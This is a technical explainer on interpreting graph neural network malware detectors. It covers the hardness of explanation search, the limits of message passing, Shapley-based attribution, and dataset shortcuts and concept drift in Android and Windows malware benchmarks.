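An explainer scores the nodes or edges of a graph by their importance to a classifier's verdict. Many explainers adapt ideas from image classification, where the usual explanation is a heat map that colours the pixels that mattered most. Explanations of this kind are harder to draw and compare for program graphs than for images, and much harder to compute.

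### Why a heat map does not fit a graph

Researchers often call graphs "non-Euclidean" data. In a photograph, every pixel has a row and a column, every pixel away from the border has the same number of neighbours, and software can scale any two photographs to the same size. *Geometric deep learning* (Bronstein, Bruna and colleagues, 2016) lists properties that non-Euclidean data lack, including a common system of coordinates and shift-invariance, which means that a pattern stays the same when it moves sideways. Without these, even convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, has no obvious definition. The toy program's CFG, for example, has no left or right, and B2 has three neighbours while B5 has one.

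The nodes have no fixed order either. The adjacency matrix lists the blocks from B1 to B5, but five blocks can be numbered in 120 ways, and each numbering of this graph gives a different matrix for the same program. A heat map over the matrix would change with the numbering. Blocks do have addresses in the file, but a compiler can reorder the blocks, and a GNN doesn't use the addresses.

This also makes it difficult to compare two explanations. If two portraits have the same size and alignment, we can subtract one heat map from the other pixel by pixel. But block 3 of one program and block 3 of another have only their number in common, and one program may have five blocks while the other has thousands. An analyst would first have to work out which blocks correspond. FCGs are a partial exception, because system functions such as `send` are the same in every program that calls them. A program's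 own functions would still have to be matched.

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, point out another difference. Many image explainers learn a soft mask that dims unimportant pixels, which still leaves a valid image. But the jump from B2 to B4 either exists or doesn't, so a weight of 0.5 on that edge describes no possible program. Image methods can also miss the edges. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) notes that an image is a regular grid graph whose nodes hold all the features, so methods designed for images assign all the credit to nodes. In the toy program, such a method would give no credit to the edge from B3 back to B2, although that edge creates the loop.

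### The number of possible explanations

The usual alternative to a heat map is an explanatory subgraph, the part of the graph that an explainer presents as the reason for the verdict. The toy graph has 5 edges, and each is either in the subgraph or out of it, so there are 2⁵ = 32 candidates, few enough for a computer to try them all.

*CFGExplainer* (Herath, Wakodikar et al.) uses a dataset of Windows programs whose CFGs have up to 7,352 blocks and 13,576 edges. A graph with 13,576 edges has 2^13,576 edge subsets, or about 10^4,087. Fixing the size of the explanation in advance doesn't help much, because there are still more than 10^1,595 ways to choose a fifth of 7,352 blocks.

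Finding the best explanation seems to be hard, and not just because there are so many candidates. A road map also contains an astronomical number of routes, yet a satnav finds the shortest one in a moment. *SliceGX* (2025) proves that checking whether a given subgraph qualifies as an explanation under its definition takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Finding the best subgraph, however, is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Nobody knows such a method. The hardness proof uses the maximum coverage problem, in which one must choose a limited number of sets that together cover as many items as possible.

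*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) has a stronger result for ordinary neural networks with ReLU. The task is to find the smallest set of inputs that preserves the verdict when all the other inputs take a neutral baseline value. This is NP-complete, and unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest, for any $\epsilon$ above zero, where *n* is the number of inputs. Since returning all *n* inputs is at most *n* times too many, this rules out almost any useful guarantee. The theorem covers the worst case, so a particular malware detector may be easier to explain.

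A more modest goal is a subgraph from which nothing more can be removed. The natural method is greedy deletion, which removes one block at a time for as long as the verdict holds. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a network classifies a program as malicious when blocks B3, B4 and B5 are all present, harmless when only two of them are, and malicious again when only B3 is. Removing any single block changes the verdict, so greedy deletion keeps all three, even though B3 alone would be enough. The paper proves that greedy deletion does work for global explanations, which have to hold for every input, because adding more to a global explanation never makes it worse. But an analyst usually wants the reason for one file, and the paper finds that several versions of that problem are computationally hard.

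*Generating Robust Counterfactual Witnesses for Graph Neural Networks* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) requires more than a small subgraph. The subgraph must also yield the verdict by itself, change the verdict when removed, and still do both after up to *k* disturbances to the graph. Finding or even checking such a subgraph ranges from tractable to co-NP-hard, depending on the setting.

The smallest subgraph could also be misleading. Suppose the toy program contained the scrambling loop in two separate functions, and either copy was enough for a verdict of malicious. The smallest explanation would contain one copy, but deleting that copy would leave the verdict unchanged. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) distinguishes a minimal subgraph that identifies the class from a subgraph that contains all the causes of the prediction. It proves that on some tasks the minimal subgraph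 gets the lowest possible faithfulness score. This problem seems especially likely with malware that reuses code, or with an emulated CFG that has many copies of one block.

### Scoring every pair of blocks

Explainers avoid the full search by scoring edges or nodes and keeping the highest. The scoring can still be expensive if the software handles the graph badly. Herath and colleagues calculate an upper limit for PGExplainer, an explainer that describes each edge by joining the embeddings of the two blocks at its ends. Their embeddings have 128 numbers, so a pair of blocks needs 256. If the software reserves a place for every possible pair, the input contains

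$$7{,}352^2 \times 256 \approx 13.8 \text{ billion numbers.}$$

At four bytes each, that is about 55 gigabytes, and their graphics card had 12. They also padded smaller graphs to 7,352 nodes with empty nodes, so a small program could need as much memory.

Almost all of those places would be empty, because only 13,576 of the 54 million ordered pairs, or about 0.025%, can have an edge, and an explainer doesn't need to score edges that don't exist. Listing only the real edges shrinks the input to 13,576 × 256, or about 3.5 million numbers, which take up 14 megabytes. Scoring blocks instead of edges takes 7,352 × 128, or less than a million numbers. The memory problem therefore comes mostly from how the software stores the graph, but better code would not remove the search problem.

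### How the network loses track of location

A score that takes little compute is useful only if it identifies the right code. Message passing causes the first loss of information about location. In the toy network, two rounds of averaging and a sum readout give a total of 4.59. Because the network is linear, we can calculate exactly how much each block contributed to that total.

| Block | Arithmetic instructions | Final value | Gradient | True contribution |
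|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 open | 0 | 0.875 | 0.77 | 0 |
| B2 loop test | 1 | 1.146 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| B3 XOR body | 4 | 1.875 | 0.77 | 3.08 |
| B4 send | 0 | 0.528 | 1.17 | 0 |
| B5 exit | 0 | 0.167 | 0.78 | 0 |

About a third of the total final value is in B1, B4 and B5, which contain no arithmetic. Class activation mapping (CAM), a method from image classification, also scores nodes from their final embeddings. Yuan and colleagues warn that CAM relies on the heuristic assumption that a node's final embedding reflects the importance of its input, which is wrong in this example.

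The gradient column shows how much the total would rise if a block had one more arithmetic instruction. It ranks B2 first and B3 joint last, because B2 passes its value to more neighbours. A gradient measures sensitivity, which is not the same as importance, and Yuan and colleagues make this criticism of explainers that use squared gradients as scores. Multiplying each gradient by the block's count gives the true contributions here, but only because the toy network has no ReLU. In a real network, a block's effect can depend on which other blocks are present.

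The readout then merges the nodes into one total, 4.59, which doesn't show which block produced it, and many other programs would give the same total. An explainer with access to the program and the network can work backwards from the total or change one block at a time, but it may find no unique way to divide the credit. If a network flags a program only when it contains both the XOR loop and the call to `send`, deleting either one removes the flag, and the network provides no basis for choosing between giving the loop half the credit and giving it all.

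Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the output and every change inside it does. They then consider injective GNNs, which give different outputs for different inputs. Changing any block that can reach the output of such a network alters that output, so a strictly faithful explanation has to include all of those blocks. For a verdict on a whole program, that means the entire graph, which is useless as an explanation. Even in the toy network, one more arithmetic instruction in B5 would raise the total by 0.78. The theorem doesn't apply if we only ask whether the yes-or-no verdict changes, and practical tests of faithfulness allow only some kinds of change. Still, it suggests that the more differences a network can register, the less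 a faithful explanation can leave out.

The third loss happens before the GNN starts, when a pipeline adds up the vectors of a block's instructions and stores only the total in the graph. With two bytes scrambled per pass, B3's count vector is (4, 4, 0, 0, 1), and its four arithmetic instructions are two XORs and two additions to the counter. No calculation on the graph can divide the credit between the XORs and the additions. Richer encodings distinguish XOR from addition, but different sets of instructions can still share a total, and two identical instructions always receive the same credit. Someone who still has the disassembly could delete the XORs, recompute the vector and run the network again. Otherwise, the remedy is a much larger graph in which each node is a single instruction.

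### Finding a known pattern in a new program

Suppose an analyst accepts an explanation, say the scrambling loop followed by a call to `send`, and wants to know which other programs contain it. A program contains the pattern if each block of the pattern can be assigned to a different block of the program's graph so that every edge of the pattern is also an edge there. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the subgraph isomorphism problem, which is NP-complete in general. One way to see why is to consider a pattern that is a ring with as many nodes as the graph. A match is then a route that visits every node exactly once and returns to the start, and deciding whether such a route exists is also NP-complete.

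A program can find a five-block pattern in a graph of 7,352 blocks without trying all of the about 2 × 10^19 possible assignments. It can test each block in turn as the counterpart of B2 and follow the edges from there. Most blocks have one or two exits, so this takes perhaps tens of thousands of steps. NP-completeness is therefore less of an obstacle than it sounds for small connected patterns in a sparse CFG, though larger patterns and graphs with hubs are harder. A malware author can also break an exact match by inserting one junk block between B4 and B5.

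The problem is harder if a computer also has to discover the patterns. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, propose explanations with two levels: a set of subgraphs that account for a class label, and a few smaller patterns that summarise them. They apply the method to molecules that cause mutations, where a pattern can be a chemical group that chemists already know to be harmful. Similar patterns for malware would give analysts something to search for in new files. Checking such an explanation is NP-complete, because it requires subgraph isomorphism tests. Under standard assumptions, finding the best one would be hard even for a computer that could solve NP problems instantly. Chen and colleagues therefore use an approximation that guarantees at least half the best possible score. The score measures how strongly the chosen nodes influence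 the network and how varied they are, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the code is malicious.

### Structures that message passing cannot detect

An explanation may attribute a malicious verdict to the shape of the code, such as three functions that call one another in a ring. The ring can only be the reason for the network's verdict if the network can detect it. The Weisfeiler-Leman (WL) test sets a limit on what the network can detect. The test gives every node a colour based on its features, then recolours each node in rounds according to its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. If two graphs ever differ in how many nodes they have of some colour, they are different graphs, but if the counts always agree, the test cannot tell them apart.

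Message passing follows the same steps as the basic test, with embeddings in place of colours, so it can't do any better. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) states that an ordinary message-passing network gives equal outputs for two graphs that the test fails to distinguish.

For example, two apps might each have six methods, all with the same features. In the first app, the methods call one another in a single ring of six. In the second, they form two separate rings of three. Every method in both apps has one caller and calls one other method, so in each round all twelve receive the same information and the network computes the same embedding for each. The two apps therefore get identical scores whether the readout takes the sum, mean or maximum, and however long the network trains. The artificial `dummyMain` node that Zhu and colleagues connect to every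 method doesn't help, because its neighbours also have the same embeddings in both apps.

In practice, node features often distinguish graphs that the WL test can't tell apart by their connections alone. If one method in each app also had a feature marking that it uses the internet, a few rounds would be enough to distinguish the ring of six from the rings of three. Graph neural networks that describe functions only by their connections are more likely to miss such differences. The WL test already captures, within two rounds, all five connection statistics that Malhotra and colleagues used, so adding them doesn't raise the limit. Designers can also overcome the limit by adding counts of triangles or other small structures to the network, or by giving the readout access to the adjacency matrix again.

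However, Eitan, Eliasof and colleagues (2025) prove in *On The Expressive Power of GNN Derivatives* that a GNN's derivatives can contain structural information that its output lacks. Their simplest example is a three-layer network without ReLU that computes $A^3X$, where $X$ holds the node features. The derivative of a node's final value with respect to its own starting value is the node's diagonal entry in $A^3$, which counts the three-step walks that return to it. The sum of these entries over all nodes, divided by six, is the number of triangles. If we ignore the direction of calls, each method in the two small rings has a value of 2, which gives a total of 12 and therefore two triangles. Each method in the ring of six has a value of 0.

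An explainer that used these derivatives could therefore highlight the triangles in the second app, even though the network gives both apps the same score. Explainers more often use the derivative of the network's overall output. With a sum readout, that derivative is 8 for every method in both apps, so it doesn't distinguish them. The choice of derivative therefore determines whether a gradient-based explanation reveals structure that did not affect the verdict.

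Trained networks can miss far more differences between graphs than the WL limit requires. In *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) started with random node features or random edges and adjusted them until a trained network's internal values nearly matched those for a real graph. With several standard types of GNN, the resulting graphs differed greatly from the originals in features or structure. Changes to the networks and their training reduced the effect but did not remove it. The study tested networks that classify individual nodes, in datasets such as Cora, and did not include malware detectors. If detectors behave similarly, an analyst might see a meaningful structure in an explanatory subgraph when the network would have responded the same way to a very different subgraph.

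### When exact credit becomes affordable

The Shapley value, from game theory, is a principled way to divide credit among the nodes. It treats them as players who join a team one by one. A node's value is the average change in the network's output when that node joins, taken over all possible orders. If a verdict needs both the XOR loop and the call to `send`, each gets half the credit. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the full graph and the output with every node masked.

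Masking a node usually means replacing its features with a baseline, and the Shapley values depend on which baseline is used. With a baseline of zero, the toy program's Shapley values are the true contributions in the table above. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) uses the average over the graph, which is 1 here. B2 has exactly one arithmetic instruction, so it would get no credit with that baseline.

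Calculating exact Shapley values normally requires running the network on every subset of nodes, 2^7,352 times for the largest CFG. Muschalik and colleagues show how to avoid most of these runs. In a network with *ℓ* layers, a node's embedding depends only on its receptive field, the nodes at most *ℓ* steps away. If the readout and the output layer are both linear, the final score is a sum of separate terms, one for each node's embedding. Two nodes can then affect the score jointly only if some node has both of them in its receptive field. Their method, GraphSHAP-IQ, runs the network only on subsets that fit inside a single receptive field, and the number of runs is at most

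$$\sum_{i} 2^{|\mathcal{N}_i^{(\ell)}|} \leq n \cdot 2^{n_{\max}^{(\ell)}}$$

where $|\mathcal{N}_i^{(\ell)}|$ is the size of node *i*'s receptive field and $n_{\max}^{(\ell)}$ is the size of the largest. The cost is exponential in the size of the receptive field but only linear in the size of the graph. In the toy program, a one-layer network needs 20 runs instead of 32. With two layers, B2's receptive field covers the whole program, and all 32 are necessary.

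For one molecule with 30 atoms, GraphSHAP-IQ needed 7,693 model runs, while the standard calculation would need about a billion. In networks with one or two layers, it needed fewer than 100,000 runs for some molecular graphs with more than 100 nodes, compared with over 10^30 for the standard calculation.

CFGs look like good candidates because they are sparse. If the 7,352 blocks and 13,576 edges belong to the same graph, a block has 3.7 connections on average, counting both directions. The table below applies the bound to 7,352 blocks that all have three or four connections, assuming that no two paths from a block lead to the same block.

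| Layers | Receptive field, 3 connections | Runs | Receptive field, 4 connections | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 blocks | 118,000 | 5 blocks | 235,000 |
| 2 | 10 blocks | 7.5 million | 17 blocks | 964 million |
| 3 | 22 blocks | 31 billion | 53 blocks | 6.6 × 10^19 |

At a thousand runs a second, 7.5 million take about two hours and 31 billion take about a year. Exact values are therefore realistic for one layer and sometimes for two, but the network that Herath and colleagues explained had three, as did the one in Shokouhinejad and colleagues' 2025 consistency study. Real code would often need fewer runs than the table suggests, because the two sides of a branch tend to meet again and loops return to blocks already counted. A network that passes information only along the direction of the edges would also need fewer. If each block has two predecessors, three layers of such a network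 reach at most 15 blocks, which means about 240 million runs, or just under three days. But in a CFG of a whole program, the first block of a widely used function may have hundreds of callers, and one such block can account for most of the runs.

Hubs like this are normal in FCGs. If 30 functions call a helper function, its receptive field has at least 31 nodes after a single layer that ignores direction, which gives at least 2 billion subsets. For a logging routine with a thousand callers, the figure is about 10^301. With `dummyMain` in the graph, one receptive field contains every method after the first layer, so the reduction disappears.

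Some malware detectors fail the linearity condition whatever graphs they analyze. The network of Herath and colleagues ends in a linear layer and seems to satisfy it, but MalGraph's maximum readout and MAGIC's sort pooling don't. Suppose a program has two identical XOR loops in distant functions. Under a maximum readout, deleting only one loop doesn't change the score, but deleting both may change the verdict. The loops therefore affect the score jointly, even though no receptive field contains both. Muschalik and colleagues observed the same kind of long-range effect when they replaced a linear output layer with a small neural network. They warn that many Shapley-based explainers for GNNs implicitly assume such effects are negligible.

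When the exact calculation takes too much computation, GraphSHAP-IQ can limit the size of the groups it considers. With a limit of two nodes, the logging routine and its thousand callers need about 500,000 runs instead of 10^301. In the experiments on molecules, this approximation beat the other methods where small groups accounted for most of the joint effects. It could be wrong for a detector that reacts only when a program opens a file, scrambles it and sends it, because that is a joint effect of at least three nodes.

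## What detection benchmarks show

Even an exact Shapley value describes only the network, which can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. Suppose one compiler produced every harmless program in a dataset and put the same start-up routine at the front of each file, while other compilers produced all the malware. A network could separate the two classes by that routine alone and do well on test programs from the same dataset. A faithful explainer would correctly highlight the routine, but an analyst would learn nothing from this about what the malware does.

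Researchers call a pattern like this a shortcut. A high test score doesn't rule one out, because the shortcut also works on the test programs. Researchers can learn more by changing the test, for example by using programs from later years, or by seeing how well a simpler model does on the same task.

### Copies of the same app

Many Android apps are copies of others. People change an existing app's icon or background and release it under a new name, or upload the same app to several stores. The copies can have different hashes but identical call graphs.

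Hossain and colleagues looked for such copies in three Android datasets. They counted FCGs as duplicates only if six measurements matched exactly, including the numbers of nodes and edges and the size of the largest connected piece. Duplicates made up about 40% of *MalNet-Tiny*, 41% of CICMalDroid (17,341 apps from 2018) and 51% of a sample of 100,000 graphs from the full *MalNet*. The true shares are probably higher, because this check would miss a copy with one extra function.

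In the experiments, a random 70% of the graphs went into the training set. If a test app has one copy elsewhere in the data, there is therefore about a 70% chance that the copy is in the training set. If it has three, the chance that at least one is there is about 97%. The model can then classify the app correctly by matching it to a copy, without recognising anything malicious.

After Hossain and colleagues removed the duplicates from *MalNet-Tiny* and retrained the models, GIN's accuracy fell from 89.8% to 80.8%, while GCN and GraphSAGE lost about 10 and 11 points. Some of this loss may come from having less training data, since 2,000 of the 5,000 graphs were removed. But a model that used only statistics of the whole graph, such as its number of functions, lost 13.7 points, while one that used the app's size, names and permissions lost only 4.0. Copies have identical graph statistics,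 but repackaging can change an app's name and size, so we'd expect roughly this pattern if the models had been recognizing copies from the training data. Duplicates presumably also raised the 97.7% accuracy that Malhotra and colleagues reported for GIN on *MalNet-Tiny*.

### A harder set of call graphs

Hossain and colleagues built a dataset, Better Call Graphs (BCG), to avoid these problems. They downloaded more than 125,000 apps from two research archives, AndroZoo and VirusShare, and kept those that were at least 1 megabyte and dated from 2017 or later. About 60,000 apps remained, of which about 50,000 had at least 100 functions in their call graphs. Removing duplicates reduced these to 10,057.

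The dataset includes 5,986 harmless apps, whose graphs average 30,400 nodes and 64,600 edges. The Trojans' graphs average 22,700 nodes. The main task is to assign each app to one of 26 classes, one for harmless apps and 25 for types of malware such as adware. The team ran every experiment ten times with different random seeds.

The three GNNs had five layers each and represented every function by its local degree profile, the same five connection statistics that Malhotra and colleagues used. For comparison, the team trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features. One forest used the connection statistics, summarised over the whole graph. Another used features unrelated to the graph, including the app's size, requested permissions and libraries.

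The table also gives macro-F1, the unweighted average of each class's F1 score, so a class with five apps counts as much as one with 5,000.

| Model | Accuracy, *MalNet-Tiny* | Accuracy, *MalNet-Tiny* without duplicates | Accuracy, BCG | Macro-F1, BCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 11.3% |
| GIN | 89.8% | 80.8% | 72.0% | 10.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 76.5% | 65.1% | 59.7% | 6.0% |
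| Forest, connection statistics | 86.6% | 77.9% | 75.2% | 18.3% |
| Forest, whole-graph statistics | 80.5% | 66.8% | 70.5% | 14.9% |
| Forest, app features | 78.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% | 11.9% |
| Forest, all of these | 89.6% | 83.8% | 77.1% | 18.8% |
| Always "harmless" | – | – | 59.5% | 2.9% |

GraphSAGE was no more accurate than labeling every app harmless. The GCN and GIN did better, but still worse than a random forest that used the same connection statistics without message passing. The gap was wider in classifying malware families, where the best forest reached a macro-F1 of 21.5% and no GNN exceeded 3.5%.

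There are several likely reasons. The GNNs' input included how many connections each function had but not what the function did, so a function that sends text messages looked the same as any other with similar neighbours. The GNNs also had to learn to condense an average of 27,000 functions per graph into 64 numbers, from only about 7,000 training graphs. The forests started with a ready-made summary, and forests tend to do well on small tables of data. App features add information that an FCG lacks. For example, a torch app's request for permission to send text messages is suspicious whatever the app's call graph looks like.

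The comparison was also somewhat unequal. Hossain and colleagues tuned the number and depth of the trees on validation data, but used fixed settings from the *MalNet* experiments for the GNNs. GNNs tuned for BCG, with features that describe each function's code, might well beat the forests. Still, the results show that message passing gave these particular GNNs no advantage over a much simpler summary of the graph.

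### Is macro-F1 too harsh?

A high macro-F1 is hard for any model to reach on this dataset, so 18.8% is less poor than it looks. Macro-F1 weights all 26 classes equally, and 18 of them have 25 graphs or fewer, which leaves at most about five per class for testing. These 18 classes contain 211 graphs in total, 2% of the dataset, but determine 69% of the score. A model that classified the eight larger classes perfectly and missed all the small ones would score only 31%.

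The labels add to the difficulty. Seventeen classes have composite names such as "adware++trojan", which the team used when antivirus engines' votes tied. Classifying one of the 318 apps in that class as adware counts as an error, even though as many engines labeled the app adware as labeled it a Trojan. A detector that confuses adware with a Trojan has still identified the app as malware, so poor scores on types don't necessarily mean poor detection.

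The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why the GNNs score lower than the forests. On the generous assumption that the 18 small classes contributed nothing to any model's score, the best forest's macro-F1 would correspond to an average F1 of 61% on the eight larger classes, compared with 37% for the GCN, about 33% for GIN and about 20% for GraphSAGE. The forests also lead on accuracy, which the small classes hardly affect.

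### Dates and collections as shortcuts

About 99% of the apps in *MalNet* date from before 2017, and all the later ones are harmless. A model trained on *MalNet* could therefore learn that newer Android code is harmless. BCG contains only newer apps, but its classes are also unevenly spread over the years. It has 3,897 harmless apps and 52 malicious ones from 2021, and 1,381 harmless and 2,921 malicious ones from 2022.

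Based on the yearly counts that Hossain and colleagues publish, a detector that knew only each app's year and chose the more common label for that year would correctly classify 82% of BCG as malicious or harmless. Their models weren't given the year as a feature, but Android's libraries change over time and leave traces in the call graph, so a model might be able to infer the year even after duplicates are removed.

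Windows datasets have a similar weakness because harmless programs are hard to obtain. *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) explains that copyright restricts the sharing of much Windows software, and that researchers who publish malware risk legal liability. Many researchers therefore publish only features, which are not enough to rebuild a CFG. The paper's dataset, CIC-DGG-2025, takes its programs from three of the few collections that offer the actual files: BODMAS, DikeDataset and the PE Malware Machine Learning Dataset.

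If most of the malware came from one collection and most of the harmless programs from another, a network could learn to tell the collections apart by differences such as age, compiler or packing. The same concern applies to MalGraph, because Ling and colleagues took its training malware from VirusTotal and its harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows.

According to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, an index file lists the label and source collection of every program, so anyone with the dataset could check for the shortcut. They could train a detector on two collections and test it on the third. They could also train a network to guess which collection a harmless program came from. If it succeeded, the shortcut would be available to a detector, though the detector might not use it. Neither the dataset's documentation nor the team's overview mentions such a test, and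 neither gives the mix of malicious and harmless programs in each collection.

Shokouhinejad and colleagues studied explanations on this dataset, but their measures would not reveal the problem. They measured accuracy, fidelity to the model's behaviour and consistency when the input changes slightly. An explanation could score well on all three by highlighting a compiler's start-up routine, as long as the network relied on that routine.

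CIC-DGG-2025 may also let a model classify some test graphs by matching them to graphs in its training data, because the institute deliberately keeps CFGs of identical shape and leaves users to remove them. It suggests first comparing the numbers of nodes, edges and separate components, then running an exact test for identical shape on the graphs that match. Two CFGs of the same shape can still contain different instructions, so they aren't always duplicate inputs to the network.

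### What the edges add

A GNN might score well because of the calls between functions or because its node features describe the functions well. *Graph neural network based function call graph embedding for malware classification* (Someya, Otsubo and Otsuka, 2023) compares two classifiers to separate these explanations. Both describe each function of a Windows program by 100 numbers from SAFE, a network that summarises a function's instructions. One classifier passes these numbers between functions through three GraphSAGE layers. The other replaces GraphSAGE with ordinary layers that process each function separately. The classifiers are otherwise the same, so any difference in their scores comes from the calls between functions.

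The task was to name the malware family, and the data included no harmless programs.

| Dataset | Programs | Macro-F1 with edges | Macro-F1 without edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareBazaar, six families | 3,927 | 98.27% | 97.00% |
| Microsoft challenge, nine families | 10,810 | 98.31% | 97.60% |

The edges raised accuracy by 1.12 points on the first dataset, or about 44 programs, and by 0.16 points on the second, the Microsoft data, or about 17 programs. The gain on the Microsoft data is also much smaller than the standard deviation between rounds of cross-validation, which was 0.70 points.

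Someya and colleagues then looked at where the edges helped. They grouped programs by their number of functions, on the assumption that programs of the same family and size are close relatives. In groups of more than 100 programs, both classifiers made almost no errors. The difference between them appeared in groups of fewer than 15. All 209 programs in the Heodo family had one of two function counts, and both classifiers got every one right. These programs may differ only in details such as the address they contact, which makes Heodo a very easy test.

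The classifier without edges got nine programs from the GuLoader family wrong, and the one with edges got all nine right. Eight of the nine were written in Delphi, while 552 of the 555 GuLoader programs that both classifiers got right were written in Visual Basic. The classifier without edges may have learned to recognise Visual Basic more than GuLoader. The edges seem to have helped the other classifier avoid this shortcut, though nine programs aren't much evidence.

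Malhotra and colleagues had found a much bigger benefit from message passing on *MalNet-Tiny*, but their features described only a function's connections, not its code. Edges probably add less when the features already summarise the instructions.

In *Partition-Matched Evaluation of Community Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether communities of functions are a stable sign of what an app does, even after its developer has rewritten the details. Functions in an app tend to form these communities, groups that call one another more than they call the rest of the program. One community might handle payments and another advertising.

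The team used Leiden, a standard algorithm, to find communities of functions in each call graph, and described them by six numbers. Three depend only on the number and sizes of the communities. The other three also depend on which functions are in which community. One of those three is modularity, which measures how many more calls stay inside the communities than we'd expect by chance.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues randomly shuffled the functions among groups of the same sizes and recomputed the six numbers. If real communities matter, they should help the classifier more than shuffled ones. The classifier was an ordinary neural network that received these numbers and a summary of the connection statistics. The team trained it on *MalNet-Tiny* and tested it on both that dataset and Common, which has the same five class labels but different types of malware.

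| Features | Macro-F1, *MalNet-Tiny* | Macro-F1, Common |
|---|---|---|
| Connection statistics | 78.7% | 52.2% |
| With real communities | 81.3% | 51.9% |
| With shuffled communities | 80.5% | 52.7% |
| Function metadata alone | 91.5% | 51.6% |

Real communities added 2.6 points on *MalNet-Tiny* and shuffled ones added 1.8, so most of the gain came from the number and sizes of the groups. Neither kind helped noticeably on Common. Over five different shuffles, scores fell from *MalNet-Tiny* to Common by an average of 27.9 points with shuffled communities and 29.4 with real ones, a difference of −1.5 points (95% interval −4.2 to 1.2). Leaving out modularity raised the score on Common slightly, to 53.6%.

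The metadata row is the most worrying. Zhu and colleagues summarised 201 numbers about each function, which scored almost 13 points higher than the connection statistics on *MalNet-Tiny*. On Common, the advantage disappeared. A detector with these features would look far better on the familiar benchmark, but its explanations could point to plausible details that no longer help once the malware changes.

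Part of the fall probably comes from duplicates, because the team kept the published training and test sets of *MalNet-Tiny*. When Hossain and colleagues removed duplicates, the macro-F1 of a forest using connection statistics fell by about 8 points, so duplicates alone are unlikely to explain a fall of 26 points or more. The team also tested hand-made summaries of communities, and a GNN might extract more useful information from the same graphs.

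### Training on old apps and testing on new ones

Concept drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when new programs differ from those a model was trained on. Hossain and colleagues give the example of Android malware, which could once be spotted by checking whether an app sent details of the phone's SIM card over the network. Harmless apps now do this too, for two-factor authentication and even to identify players on a game's leaderboard. The old rule was reasonable, and an explanation based on it would have made sense to an analyst, but it no longer distinguishes malware from harmless apps.

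To measure drift in BCG, the team trained random forests on earlier apps and tested them on later ones. Average accuracy was 56.4%, compared with 74.9% for a random split. Since 55.1% of the later test apps were harmless, the forests did little better than labeling every app harmless.

A second experiment is harder to interpret. Hossain and colleagues split BCG into an older and a newer half, and trained and tested separately within each. Average accuracy was 88.8% in the older half and 62.8% in the newer one, and they conclude that recent apps are harder to classify. But harmless apps made up 84.9% of the older test set and 32.7% of the newer one, so always answering "harmless" would have scored only 4 points below the forests in the older half, compared with 30 points below in the newer. The team acknowledges that the class mix may contribute to the result. Macro-F1, which depends less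 on the mix, fell only from 17.5% to 14.2%.

Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *McNdroid*, with 858,859 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. They counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. Each app has three sets of features. Static features describe its manifest and code, and dynamic features come from running it in a sandbox. The test did not use a GNN, and its graph features are 2,793 numbers computed from the FCG, such as connection statistics and whether the app calls particular sensitive Android functions.

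All the models were trained on apps from 2013. The table gives results for LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The figures in brackets are AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious app gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

| Features | F1 (AUC), 2014 | F1 (AUC), 2016–2017 | F1 (AUC), 2018–2025 |
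|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 91.6% (98.4%) | 40.3% (82.3%) | 35.7% (84.0%) |
| Dynamic | 85.2% (94.0%) | 34.7% (74.5%) | 25.3% (65.1%) |
| Graph | 91.5% (98.1%) | 32.6% (81.5%) | 29.8% (76.4%) |
| Best combination | 92.6% (98.7%) | 39.7% (78.9%) | 47.9% (79.1%) |

The fall in F1 exaggerates the drift in the last few years because malware made up 40% of the apps in 2013 but only about 1% in 2024 and 2025. A detector that always catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of 85% with the class mix of 2013, but 28% with the mix of 2025. AUC doesn't depend on the mix, and it still fell from 98.1% to 76.4% for the graph features, so the drift is real.

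The graph features changed more over the years than the static or dynamic ones, and they changed most among harmless apps. Kamol and colleagues think the likely causes are new Android functions, frameworks and development practices. A detector trained in 2013 may therefore fail later partly because it learned what a normal app looked like then. This complicates the common argument that a program's structure is harder to change than its surface. Although malware authors may find structure hard to change, ordinary developers change it all the time without trying to evade detection.

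The reasons for the verdicts shifted as well. Kamol and colleagues used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to measure how much each group of features contributed. Among the graph features, calls to Android's telephone functions accounted for 14.3% of the total in 2014 and 4.8% in 2018–2025, while the share from general graph statistics rose from 5.4% to 15.5%. An analyst can investigate calls to telephone functions, for example by checking whether the app sends paid messages. It's much less clear what an analyst can do with an unusual number of edges in the app's call graph.

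Regular retraining helps, but static features held up better than graph features in this test. With 400 newly labelled apps a month, the better of two adaptation methods reached an F1 of 62.5% with graph features and 70.5% with static features in 2018–2025.

### HYDRA and hierarchical graphs

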